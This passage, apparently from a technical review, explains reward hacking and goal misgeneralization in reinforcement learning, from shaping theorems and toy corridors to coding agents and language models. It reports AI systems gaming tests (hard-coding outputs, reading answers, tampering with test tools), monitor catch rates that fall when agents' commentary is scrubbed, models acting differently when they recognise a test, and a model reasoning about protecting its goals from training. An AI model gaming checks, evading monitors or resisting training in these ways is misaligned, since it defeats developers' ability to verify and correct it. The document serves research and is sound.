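*Robusta* (2021) restates both halves of the theorem. If the bonus has this form, every policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it. For any other bonus, there is some environment and some ordinary reward for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment, but it is not guaranteed to be harmless in all of them.

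The first half follows from adding up the discounted bonuses over an episode:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. If the final state has potential 0, the total is −Φ(s₀). This is the same for every policy, so adding it to every return cannot change which policy is best.

Case (a) of the corridor shows the cancellation. The faulty marker gives 0.1 each time the agent enters cell 5. Giving cell 5 a potential of 0.1 and every other cell a potential of 0, with no discounting, turns this reward into a potential-based bonus.

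| Step | Move | Marker as built | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 4 to 5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | cell 5 to 4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| all 50 | 25 round trips | 2.5 | 0 |

The loop now earns nothing, and walking to either coin earns exactly 1.0. The loop still earns nothing with discounting. With γ = 0.99, entering cell 5 earns 0.099, and leaving it loses 0.1 one step later, which is equivalent to losing 0.099 at the time of entry. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, each lap would then earn 60 while riding toward the goal and lose 60 while riding away.

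*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) compares the potential to height in a landscape, where a round trip always ends at the height where it began. The shaping bonus is equivalent to starting the learner with different value estimates, so it gives the agent a head start without changing what counts as success.

The guarantee can fail at the end of an episode if the code doesn't count the final potential as 0. If the corridor's limit were 49 steps, for example, a looping agent would finish in cell 5 and keep 0.1. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the classical result covers a fixed potential, whereas many current methods revise the bonus during training.

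The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, on a humanoid robot, potential-based bonuses sped up learning only marginally, although they were much less sensitive to rescaling. And a potential-based bonus preserves the optimal behavior under the ordinary reward even if that reward is flawed. Adding one to the CoastRunners score would leave the agent with just as much incentive to stay in the lagoon.

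### Measures that stand in for the goal

Often nobody can compute the goal itself, so the designers reward something easier to measure. That measure can work for the behaviour they have in mind but also reward behaviour that misses the goal. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists many cases of this. A robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one was rewarded according to the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. A hobbyist rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalised it for triggering its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. A program that repaired other programs had to fix a faulty sorting routine. The test checked only that the output was in order, so the program made the routine always return an empty list.

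A *learned reward model* is a neural network that predicts how people would judge a behaviour. It is most accurate on behaviour like its training examples, and the learning algorithm pushes the agent away from those. Even on familiar behaviour, selecting for high scores makes the scores overstate quality. Suppose a model's score is the true quality of an answer plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 answers will score about 3.5 above average, but on average half of that is error, because picking the highest score favours answers whose errors raise their scores. Quality still rises, but by less than the score. It can fall when the errors are larger on unfamiliar answers, since the top scores then come increasingly from answers that the model misjudges.

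In a robot task on the list, a classifier trained on pictures of success gave a success probability of 1.0 to a robot that had not solved the task. The robot had moved its arm into a peculiar position that the classifier's training pictures did not cover. A simulated hand fooled its human judges by moving between the camera and the object, which made it appear to grasp the object. With language models, the usual protection is to train on

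reward model's score − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model near the answers on which the score is reliable. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey what still goes wrong. Reward models tend to pick up easily learned signs of approval, such as length, formatting, an authoritative tone and agreement with the user, and training then amplifies those signs.

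Verifiers also give equal scores to answers of unequal worth, though they seem safer because they run a fixed program. A check of the final answer can't distinguish a valid derivation from a lucky guess with an invented explanation. Suppose honest attempts at a coding task pass the tests 2% of the time, and a shortcut that only imitates the expected output always passes. If the model takes the shortcut in 1% of its answers, about a third of rewarded answers are shortcuts before any training. A shortcut also earns 50 times as much reward on average as an honest attempt, so training strongly favours it. The shortcut has almost no advantage on a task that honest attempts pass 98% of the time, so the same verifier can work well on easy tasks and fail on hard ones.

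A reward may also rank every behaviour correctly and still be *too rare to learn from*. The simplest check is to count the episodes with any reward. If 10,000 episodes have produced none, the policy's chance of finding the reward is very probably below 0.03% per episode. More frequent rewards would fix this, and better exploration might too, so the repair test may support either diagnosis. If the designers meant the reward to be that rare, as in Deep Sea, it makes sense to treat the failure as a weakness of the learner.

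### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of a reward that invites these failures. They call the reward used in training the proxy. As before, J is a policy's average return under the training reward and J* its average under the true one. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

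J(π) < J(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable with respect to the true reward if some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. Otherwise, it is unhackable. Whether a proxy is hackable depends on the environment and on which policies are considered.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic alone (1) than for cleaning the other two rooms (0), while the true reward is lower (1 instead of 2). A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. When its score rises, it rises by at least 1, and leaving the kitchen dirty can lower the true reward by at most 1, so the true reward cannot fall overall.

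A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

These verdicts assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Let it act at random, and the proxy that counts two rooms becomes hackable as well:

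| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| always clean the kitchen, clean the attic half the time | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| clean only the attic, 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. An agent can vary those frequencies by tiny amounts, so a very small proxy gain can accompany a large true loss, as in the table. The problem remains even among policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy. For deterministic policies, or any finite set of policies, there are always unhackable pairs besides these two kinds.

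The theorem means that almost every imperfect reward is hackable in principle, but training will not necessarily lead to the harmful change. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative for this reason. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2022), who deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine settings. Training led to reward hacking in five of them.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition is too strict to separate useful rewards from bad ones. Its alternative starts from a reference policy, which for a language model could be the model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the remaining condition as

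J*(best policy under the proxy) < J*(reference policy)

Suppose training raises true success from 50% to 80%, while a better reward would have raised it to 95%. The proxy is hackable under the first definition because it scores the 80% policy higher than the 95% one, but there is no hacking under the second because the agent improved. The second definition is easier to use for diagnosing a failed run, because it only requires comparing the trained agent with a saved earlier one.

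### Comparing the reward with an independent measure

Both definitions use the true reward, which nobody has written down. In the main practical check, an engineer replaces it with an independent measure, which is evidence of success that the agent does not train on. For the boat, this could be the share of races finished, and for the corridor, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the coin. For a coding model, it could be a held-out set of tests or an expert's verdict on a sample of solutions. The engineer computes the reward and the independent measure on the same episodes at regular intervals and plots them together.

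| Training reward | Independent measure | What to suspect |
|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | no sign of a reward fault so far |
| rises | stays flat or falls | reward fault, environment bug or bad measure |
| stays flat | stays flat | reward too rare, or a fault from an earlier check |
| stays flat | rises | reward too coarse to register the improvement, or bad measure |

Runs in the second row often begin like those in the first. Skalse and colleagues describe runs in which the proxy and the true reward rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. In case (a), a learner may find the coin first and the marker loop later. An engineer who compared the proxy with the true reward only early in training would approve the proxy. Old checkpoints are worth keeping because the last one before the two rewards diverge may be the best agent of the run.

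An environment bug can also make the reward rise without improving the measure. When the Qbert agent made the platforms blink, its score soared, but it completed no further levels. To tell this apart from the boat race, the engineer has to check whether the environment was working as its designers intended when the agent earned the reward. The boat race's targets reappeared as intended, but Qbert failed to start its second level. If fixing the environment alone makes the reward and the measure agree again, the reward was not the source of the failure.

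The measure may also be wrong. A second set of tests might require a file name that the instructions never mention, and so fail correct solutions. The measure can also be noisy. If true success falls from 80% to 70%, the measured difference between two samples of 100 episodes each has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the drop could easily be mistaken for chance. With 500 episodes each, the standard error is 2.7 points. The quickest check is to read episodes with a high reward and a low score on the measure, because a person can usually see which of the two is wrong.

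Using the same episodes for the reward and the measure matters because, if an engineer takes the reward from training levels and the measure from new levels, a gap between them could come from the change of levels. When both come from the new levels, an agent that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward typically scores lower on both.

The measure becomes less reliable each time someone uses it to make a choice. Picking the best of 100 checkpoints by the measure favors those that it overrates by chance, just as with the learned reward model. Evaluating the chosen checkpoint on a final sample that nobody has used for selection avoids this.

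### Reading episodes and logging components

Replaying the highest-scoring episodes helps find environment bugs, and it can also reveal a reward exploit before anyone has built an independent measure. Ranking episodes by score doesn't help when a verifier scores answers 0 or 1, because an exploit earns the same 1 as a real solution. It then helps to start with unusually short successes and with successes on tasks the model otherwise almost never solves, where a shortcut has the largest advantage.

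Many rewards are sums of several parts, and a log of the total doesn't show which part the agent is collecting. In case (a), the fault is obvious from the values of the individual parts.

| Behaviour | Coin | Marker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| walks to the coin | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| loops at the marker | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The marker averages 0.05 for an agent that doesn't exploit it, because such an agent passes cell 5 only when the coin is on the right. A total reward that rises while its main component falls is a strong warning. Logging the components separately would also have shown the bicycle's progress bonus growing past 1,000, more than a direct ride to the goal can earn. Separate logs don't help when the main component is wrong, as in the boat race, where the score was the only component.

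Changing the mix of reward components can cause problems in a deployed model. In May 2025, OpenAI explained why an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, had made it excessively flattering and agreeable. The company had withdrawn the update within days. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI noted can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation before release specifically measured flattery. The explanation is plausible, but it is not a repair test, which would require training the same update again without the new reward.

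### Coding tasks that models can pass without solving

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined how often verifiers accept work from language models that does not solve the task. It covered 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks in which a model works at a computer's command line. The researchers instructed the model in each task to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task as intended. More than 40,000 attempts produced 395 candidate tasks. After further attempts on these, automatic classification and manual spot checks, the researchers confirmed 331 tasks as exploitable, or 18% of the total. The share ranged from 13% to 24% across the benchmarks.

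Most of the exploits were simple. Of the 3,632 confirmed exploit runs, 2,243 contained a solution that passed the tests without implementing any real logic, and 1,071 made up the expected output (a run could count under both). Others read the answers or interfered with the tools that the tests relied on. The weaknesses were specific to individual tasks, so repairing the shared test program would not remove them.

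The 18% describes the tasks, not how often models cheat, because the models had instructions to look for exploits. It may understate how many tasks are exploitable, since failing to find an exploit doesn't prove that none exists. Under the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 42% of its runs on the candidate tasks, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

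In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured how often models exploit a weakness without being told to. They planted exploits in 21 text games, a form of fault injection, and gave the models access to a small file system. Depending on the game, the file system contained the hidden solution, the game's source code with a bug in it, or the opponent's instructions, which the model could read or alter. A program recorded every use of a planted exploit, so no judge had to interpret the model's behaviour.

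Twelve models used an exploit in 17% of runs on average, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate for one kind of exploit was a poor predictor of its rate for another. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of the runs that included it.

In separate experiments with five models, the rate rose with the game's difficulty for most models and games. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a shortcut gains most where honest attempts usually fail. Explicitly forbidding exploits lowered the rate, but not to zero. In a series of ten Wordle games with shared memory, a model that had used the exploit once almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues tested finished models, so their rates don't show how quickly an exploit would spread during training, where each success makes the model more likely to repeat it.

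### How well automatic judges recognise exploits

People can't read every run, so many teams use a second language model to judge the runs. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 give a suspicion score to each exploit run and to 2,352 legitimate ones. They repeated this after rewriting the commentary in the runs to remove any mention of cheating, and again after deleting the commentary. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen exploit gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen legitimate run.

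| What the judge reads | AUC | Exploits caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| actions and original commentary | 0.97 | 82% |
| actions and rewritten commentary | 0.95 | 62% |
| actions only | 0.92 | 44% |

The AUC hardly changes, but the share of exploits caught falls by nearly half. The last column matters more for a training run, but even it overstates how useful the judge is when exploits are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rewarded runs are exploits. A judge that reads only the actions would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag 49 runs without exploits, so only 15% of its alarms would be correct. If it also read the original commentary, 25% would be correct.

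Other tests give quite different results. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, built TRACE, a set of 517 coding conversations, 268 of which contain an exploit. A language model wrote the conversations, with instructions to avoid obvious exploits, and software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each conversation alone and 63% when it could compare several. These are macro F1 scores, which average the judge's performance on exploits and on honest conversations, so they should not be read as the share of exploits caught. Random guessing would score about 50% on a set this evenly divided. Judges had particular trouble with exploits they could recognise only by understanding the code's purpose.

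*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) helps to explain the disagreement. It combined eleven public datasets and tested six inexpensive models as judges on 5,021 responses from six of the datasets. The best judge reached an AUC of 0.96 and an accuracy of 93%. On the two datasets with long, tool-using conversations, one of which was TRACE, the four strongest judges with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the rest. The share of exploits they caught was also about 25 to 28 percentage points lower. Tool use may not be the cause, because these two datasets also differ from the others in length, subject and how their makers produced the exploits. But they resemble current agent training more closely than short answers do, so a high average over mixed data is a poor guide to how a judge will perform in that training.

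A team can test its judge by planting a few known exploits among its runs and counting how many the judge flags. With false alarm rates like those above, the judge is better for choosing which runs a person should read than for giving verdicts. If the team subtracts the suspicion score from the reward, the judge becomes part of the reward and training favours exploits that it misses, so the team needs a new independent measure.

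## Checking which goal the agent learned

A correct reward can still leave an agent's goal undetermined, as in case (e) of the corridor. If two features always appear together in training, an agent earns the same reward whichever one it pursues, so the rewards cannot show which feature the designers care about.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a flight-booking program small enough to check by hand. It scores each flight as

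score = w₁ × price + w₂ × stops + w₃ × night

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. The program looks for weights that reproduce the past choices of a customer, Alice, who likes cheap daytime flights and strongly prefers to avoid stops. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The program settles on 1, −5 and 2, the weights of someone who likes expensive night flights. The table shows one of Alice's two past choices and adds a new one.

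| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| past: non-stop, night, price 7 | −10 | 9 |
| past: one stop, night, price 4 | −12 | 1 |
| past: one stop, day, price 8 | −13 | 3 |
| new: non-stop, day, price 4 | −4 | 4 |
| new: non-stop, night, price 9 | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights give the flight Alice took the higher score in each of her two past choices. Only one flight was non-stop each time, so her choices revealed little about how much she cares about price or time of day. The program then books the flight she likes less from the new pair.

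### CoinRun with the coin moved

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of each level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right against a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, as skilfully as before.

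An agent that ignores the coin still hits it by accident quite often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. Without the baseline, 59% could be mistaken for evidence of a partly learned goal. The gap may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and detecting it reliably would take about 3,000 levels per agent. Hiding the coin is an easier test. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, they made the coin invisible, and the agent's average reward barely changed.

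The original experiment also included agents trained on mixtures in which up to 20% of levels had a randomly placed coin. With just 2%, the agents missed the coin much less often, and larger shares helped further. The 2% mixture gives agents only a weak incentive to seek the coin, since an agent that ignored it would lose less than 1% of the total reward if it still got the coin in about 55% of the altered levels. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of every level, and their agents then found coins anywhere.

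### Cheese, gems and keys

Variety worked less well in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained with the cheese in the upper right corner ran to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location was no longer a reliable guide.

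In a second maze, the target's position was not a clue. The target in training was a yellow diagonal line, and in testing the agent could choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this is a failure depends on what the designers wanted, since training gave no evidence about whether colour or shape mattered.

In the third environment, the agent collected keys and used one up to open each chest. Only opening chests gave a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Some agents also tried to reach the keys displayed in their own inventory. The researchers suggest that keys were easier to learn from because the agent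 came across them more often than rewards.

### Two definitions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the failure by comparing two explanations of a path τ through the environment. The first treats the agent as pursuing some goal, and p_agt(τ) is the path's average probability over many possible goals. The second treats the agent as a device, a fixed set of reactions to whatever is in front of it, and p_dev(τ) is the average over many such devices. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average,

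p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The researchers tested this on paths they constructed on a small grid. A path to the goal's old position was several million times more probable under the first explanation than under the second, and random wandering was about 14 times more probable under the second. The definition works in these clear cases, but the calculation quickly becomes impossible as environments get larger.

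Shah and colleagues offer a definition that applies to any learning system. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if brief tuning is enough to make it do the task well there, relative to learning from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does that task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization then requires three things of the model in the test setting:

- it is capable of the intended goal
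- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal

The first condition narrows this definition. Suppose a coin is on a ledge that an agent never learned to reach, and the agent runs past it. The agent's path may look goal-directed and its reward is low, but Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure.

Monster Gridworld was built to show how an agent can learn a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one. Each apple gives a reward of 1, and each collision with a monster gives -1. Shields give no reward, but a shielded agent destroys any monster that hits it. Monsters were almost always present during 25-step training episodes, so pursuing "prefer shields" or "prefer shields while there are monsters" gave nearly the same reward. In 200-step tests, the agents often destroyed all the monsters. The agent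 trained on 25-step episodes then kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. It still ate some apples, so its behaviour was between what the two goals would produce. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

The other example, in which an agent follows a bot to coloured spheres in the wrong order, arose by accident. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) explains that it came out of earlier work on agents that learn from one another. With the misleading bot, the agent scored far below a random policy, even though its observations included its past rewards and so gave it the information it needed to change course.

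### Testing for the learned goal

The first step is to confirm that the rewards were correct in the training episodes. For CoinRun, this means checking that every coin gave a reward of 10 and nothing else gave a reward.

The engineer then lists the goals that would have earned the same reward in training and builds situations where those goals lead to different behaviour. A coin far from the route to the wall is better than a randomly placed one, because the agent will rarely reach it by accident. Running the same levels without the coin also helps, because if the agent behaves the same way, it was not responding to the coin.

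The last step is to check the skills that all the candidate goals need, such as dodging monsters. Briefly retraining the agent in the new situations provides stronger evidence. If it learns to fetch the moved coin much faster than a new agent does, it already had most of the necessary skills.

| Behaviour in the new situations | Skills | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| pursues the intended goal | intact | no sign of misgeneralization in these tests |
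| pursues another goal on the list | intact | goal misgeneralization |
| mixes the two | intact | partly learned goal, as in Monster Gridworld |
| fits no goal on the list | intact | probably a goal nobody listed |
| achieves nothing coherent | lost | capability misgeneralization |

If the result is capability misgeneralization, the engineer should repeat the earlier checks in the new situation to find its source.

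The test can only distinguish between goals that somebody has listed. Moving the coin shows that the CoinRun agent doesn't pursue coins, but the agent could have learned either "go right" or "go to the wall". *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a test on levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

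### Evidence from inside the network

PPO trains two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values. The same researchers compared the critic's estimates for CoinRun images with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than at the beginning or middle, and the coin made no significant difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept moving through it. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so predicting the agent's behavior from the critic alone would have led to the wrong conclusion.

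The researchers also mapped which pixels most affected the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They warned that such maps are hard to interpret and that the coin might still matter somewhat. An engineer can use the maps to find candidate goals, then test them by changing the level.

### How much variety is enough

The share of levels needed varies by game, so the 2% that helped in CoinRun isn't a general rule. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels where the intended goal and a substitute call for different behavior. In a maze where the cheese was usually in a corner, agents given ordinary training ran to the corner unless at least about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. A game with keys and chests had a similar threshold. In a third game, where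 the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough.

Training may fail to teach the intended goal if only a small share of levels separates it from a substitute. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of levels separates the goals. An agent that pursues the substitute everywhere loses at most α on average. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, that agent meets the stopping criterion. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a formal version of this, which shows that the failure is possible under these conditions, though not that it will happen.

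As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues choose training levels by regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's own return. An agent that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese has zero regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere. Replaying high-regret levels therefore gives the agent more practice on levels where the two goals require different behavior. They prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

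In the corner maze, every regret-based method tested worked when only 1% of training levels separated the goals. The strongest method generated edited copies of useful levels and was given each level's best possible return. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of separating levels, down to 0.001%. Outside such toy games, nobody knows the best possible return. When the same method estimated that return from the agent's best attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests game, probably because the agent rarely achieved a high return on the separating levels by chance. If no training level separates the goals, these methods can help only when their edits can create one that does.

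Other proposals handle the ambiguity after training. In one, a *CoinRun* agent kept learning, without rewards, in levels where the coin had been moved, and it went back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and asking a person whenever the models disagree. A system that acts only when all the models agree may ask too often to be useful.

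### Goals left over from earlier training

Many agents train on several tasks in sequence, so the list of candidate goals should include the goals of earlier tasks. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then retrained copies to find a second. They tested 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

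The agent still preferred features of the first object after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, training strengthened the agent's preference for it, and its preference for the new feature grew less. In such cases, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, although colour had more influence in the earlier maze with the yellow line. Both experiments used PPO and convolutional networks, a standard design for images, so an engineer cannot assume that either feature will dominate. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and they report strong accuracy. Such a model could help an engineer choose which goals to test first, but theirs covers only these mazes so far.

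### Is it a fault in the training data?

More varied training fixed the problem in CoinRun and Monster Gridworld. By the repair test, the source therefore seems to be the training data, and some would drop the separate category for learning the wrong goal.

One reply is that designers cannot vary every feature of the training environment. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic. It could learn to book restaurants instead of arranging meetings wherever its user prefers, because before the pandemic its user preferred restaurants. The absence of a pandemic was one of countless features that never changed in training.

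Sometimes the agent itself creates the new situation. In another of their environments, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. It learned continuously, with no separate test phase. At first it chopped too poorly to deplete the trees, so chopping faster always earned more reward, and it had no data from which to learn restraint. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint.

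The regret experiments are a third reason for doubt. When separating levels made up 1% of the supply, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal in the corner maze, but agents trained with regret-based methods did not, although both drew on the same supply. Changing only the training method would have prevented that failure, so the repair test allows more than one answer.

The objection is still right about repairs, since adding the missing situations is often the simplest fix. But calling the failure a data fault suggests that someone could find it by inspecting the data. In CoinRun, every level and every reward would look correct, and an inspector would notice the gap only after thinking of "go right" as an alternative goal.

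### Rewards in situations nobody visited

A further objection is that "correct" may be undefined in the test situation. Shah and colleagues take the intended goal from the scoring function, so their definition needs a score in the test situation as well as in training. CoinRun provides one, because its code gives 10 for the coin wherever it lies. When people supply the reward, there may be no fact about what score they would have given. In the disputed InstructGPT case, for example, the diagnosis depends on how the raters would have scored a polite refusal.

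An engineer can sometimes settle this question by giving the new situations to the same raters with the same instructions. If the raters disagree, the question may have no single answer. It still matters for the repair, because adding rare levels to training would teach the wrong behaviour if the reward is wrong in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable there, but acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in such cases.

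### What the word "goal" adds

Another objection is that behaviour alone doesn't show that an agent has a goal. An agent may run right without representing a destination. Shah and colleagues accept this, and their definition requires neither an internal representation nor a desire. The mismatch between the CoinRun agent's actor and critic is another reason not to assume that the network stores a single goal.

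The word is still useful if it predicts what an agent will do in new situations. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score s for each agent and modelling the probability that the agent chooses A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If object A scores 1 point higher than object B, for example, the agent chooses A 73% of the time. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Nothing in training required such consistency. A few preference scores therefore summarise a lot of the agent's behaviour in these mazes, but the test doesn't show that the same preferences would hold in a different kind of task.

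### How often it happens

Researchers built most of the published examples on purpose, so the examples don't show how often agents learn the wrong goal. The effort required to build them is weak evidence about this. The researchers recall that Monster Gridworld took a fair amount of adjustment. Early agents ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields until the researchers made the monsters faster. In other versions, agents seemed to move almost at random. The tree-chopping environment originally had shields too, but the researchers couldn't find an algorithm that learned to collect them.

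Shah and colleagues' example with the language model Gopher worked immediately. They gave it ten worked arithmetic problems with two unknowns each, in which the model asked for the missing values before answering. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked "What's 6?" before answering. Several of their other ideas for examples failed. In one, they expected a model that summarised news to treat real-world facts as important and to invent some when summarising essays that had none. The model sometimes made up facts, but its behaviour seemed more odd than goal-directed.

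Many of these difficulties arose because the agents didn't learn to behave competently. If that was the main obstacle, examples may become easier to produce as agents improve. But researchers also tend to publish the attempts that work, which makes goal misgeneralisation look more common than it is. Only two of Shah and colleagues' examples arose without anyone trying to produce them, the bot-following agent and InstructGPT, and the second is disputed. Shah and colleagues propose measuring the problem more directly by changing features that stayed fixed in training and counting how often the agent then pursues the wrong goal.

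### Models that recognise tests and training

Tests for the learned goal are harder to interpret if a language model can recognise them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment measured agent behaviour. With the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line only reduced the rate from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. But if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the tests it recognises can't show whether it learned "be honest" or "be honest when tested", because both goals lead to the same behaviour. CoinRun's training levels had the same problem with "get the coin" and "go right".

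The same ambiguity can arise in training. While reading evaluation transcripts at the safety lab Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, 2026) noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that training might reinforce its present actions and so shape later models. It appeared to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman suspect that this reasoning developed from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in an internal model while that model was undergoing reinforcement learning.

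A model that reasons this way could behave well in training to keep its goal from being changed, whatever that goal is. Good behaviour on correctly rewarded episodes would then be much weaker evidence that the model had learned the intended goal. Reading the model's reasoning may not show which goal it learned either. OpenAI found that after reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, a model's reasoning could become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training.

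## Sorting published failures by source

Someone who reads about a failure usually can't run these checks, since the published account may be one sentence long and the training system may no longer exist. A reader can still apply the repair test by asking which single correction would have prevented the failure, but the answer depends on what the account mentions. Public collections of these accounts differ widely on where failures begin, largely because their compilers looked in different places.

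### Lists of exploits

Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind announced the best-known list in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), which merged several scattered lists and invited anyone to submit more cases through a form. The list is limited to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", so it excludes agents that learned nothing.

The copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* saved by April 2024 has 62 entries. Of these, 26 involve evolutionary methods or simulated evolution, and 14 of those 26 come from one earlier collection of anecdotes about digital evolution. Another seven involve other kinds of program, such as a system that converts aerial photographs into maps, which leaves 29 about reinforcement learning. The copy also links to a companion list for goal misgeneralisation, so agents that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward mostly belong on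 that list.

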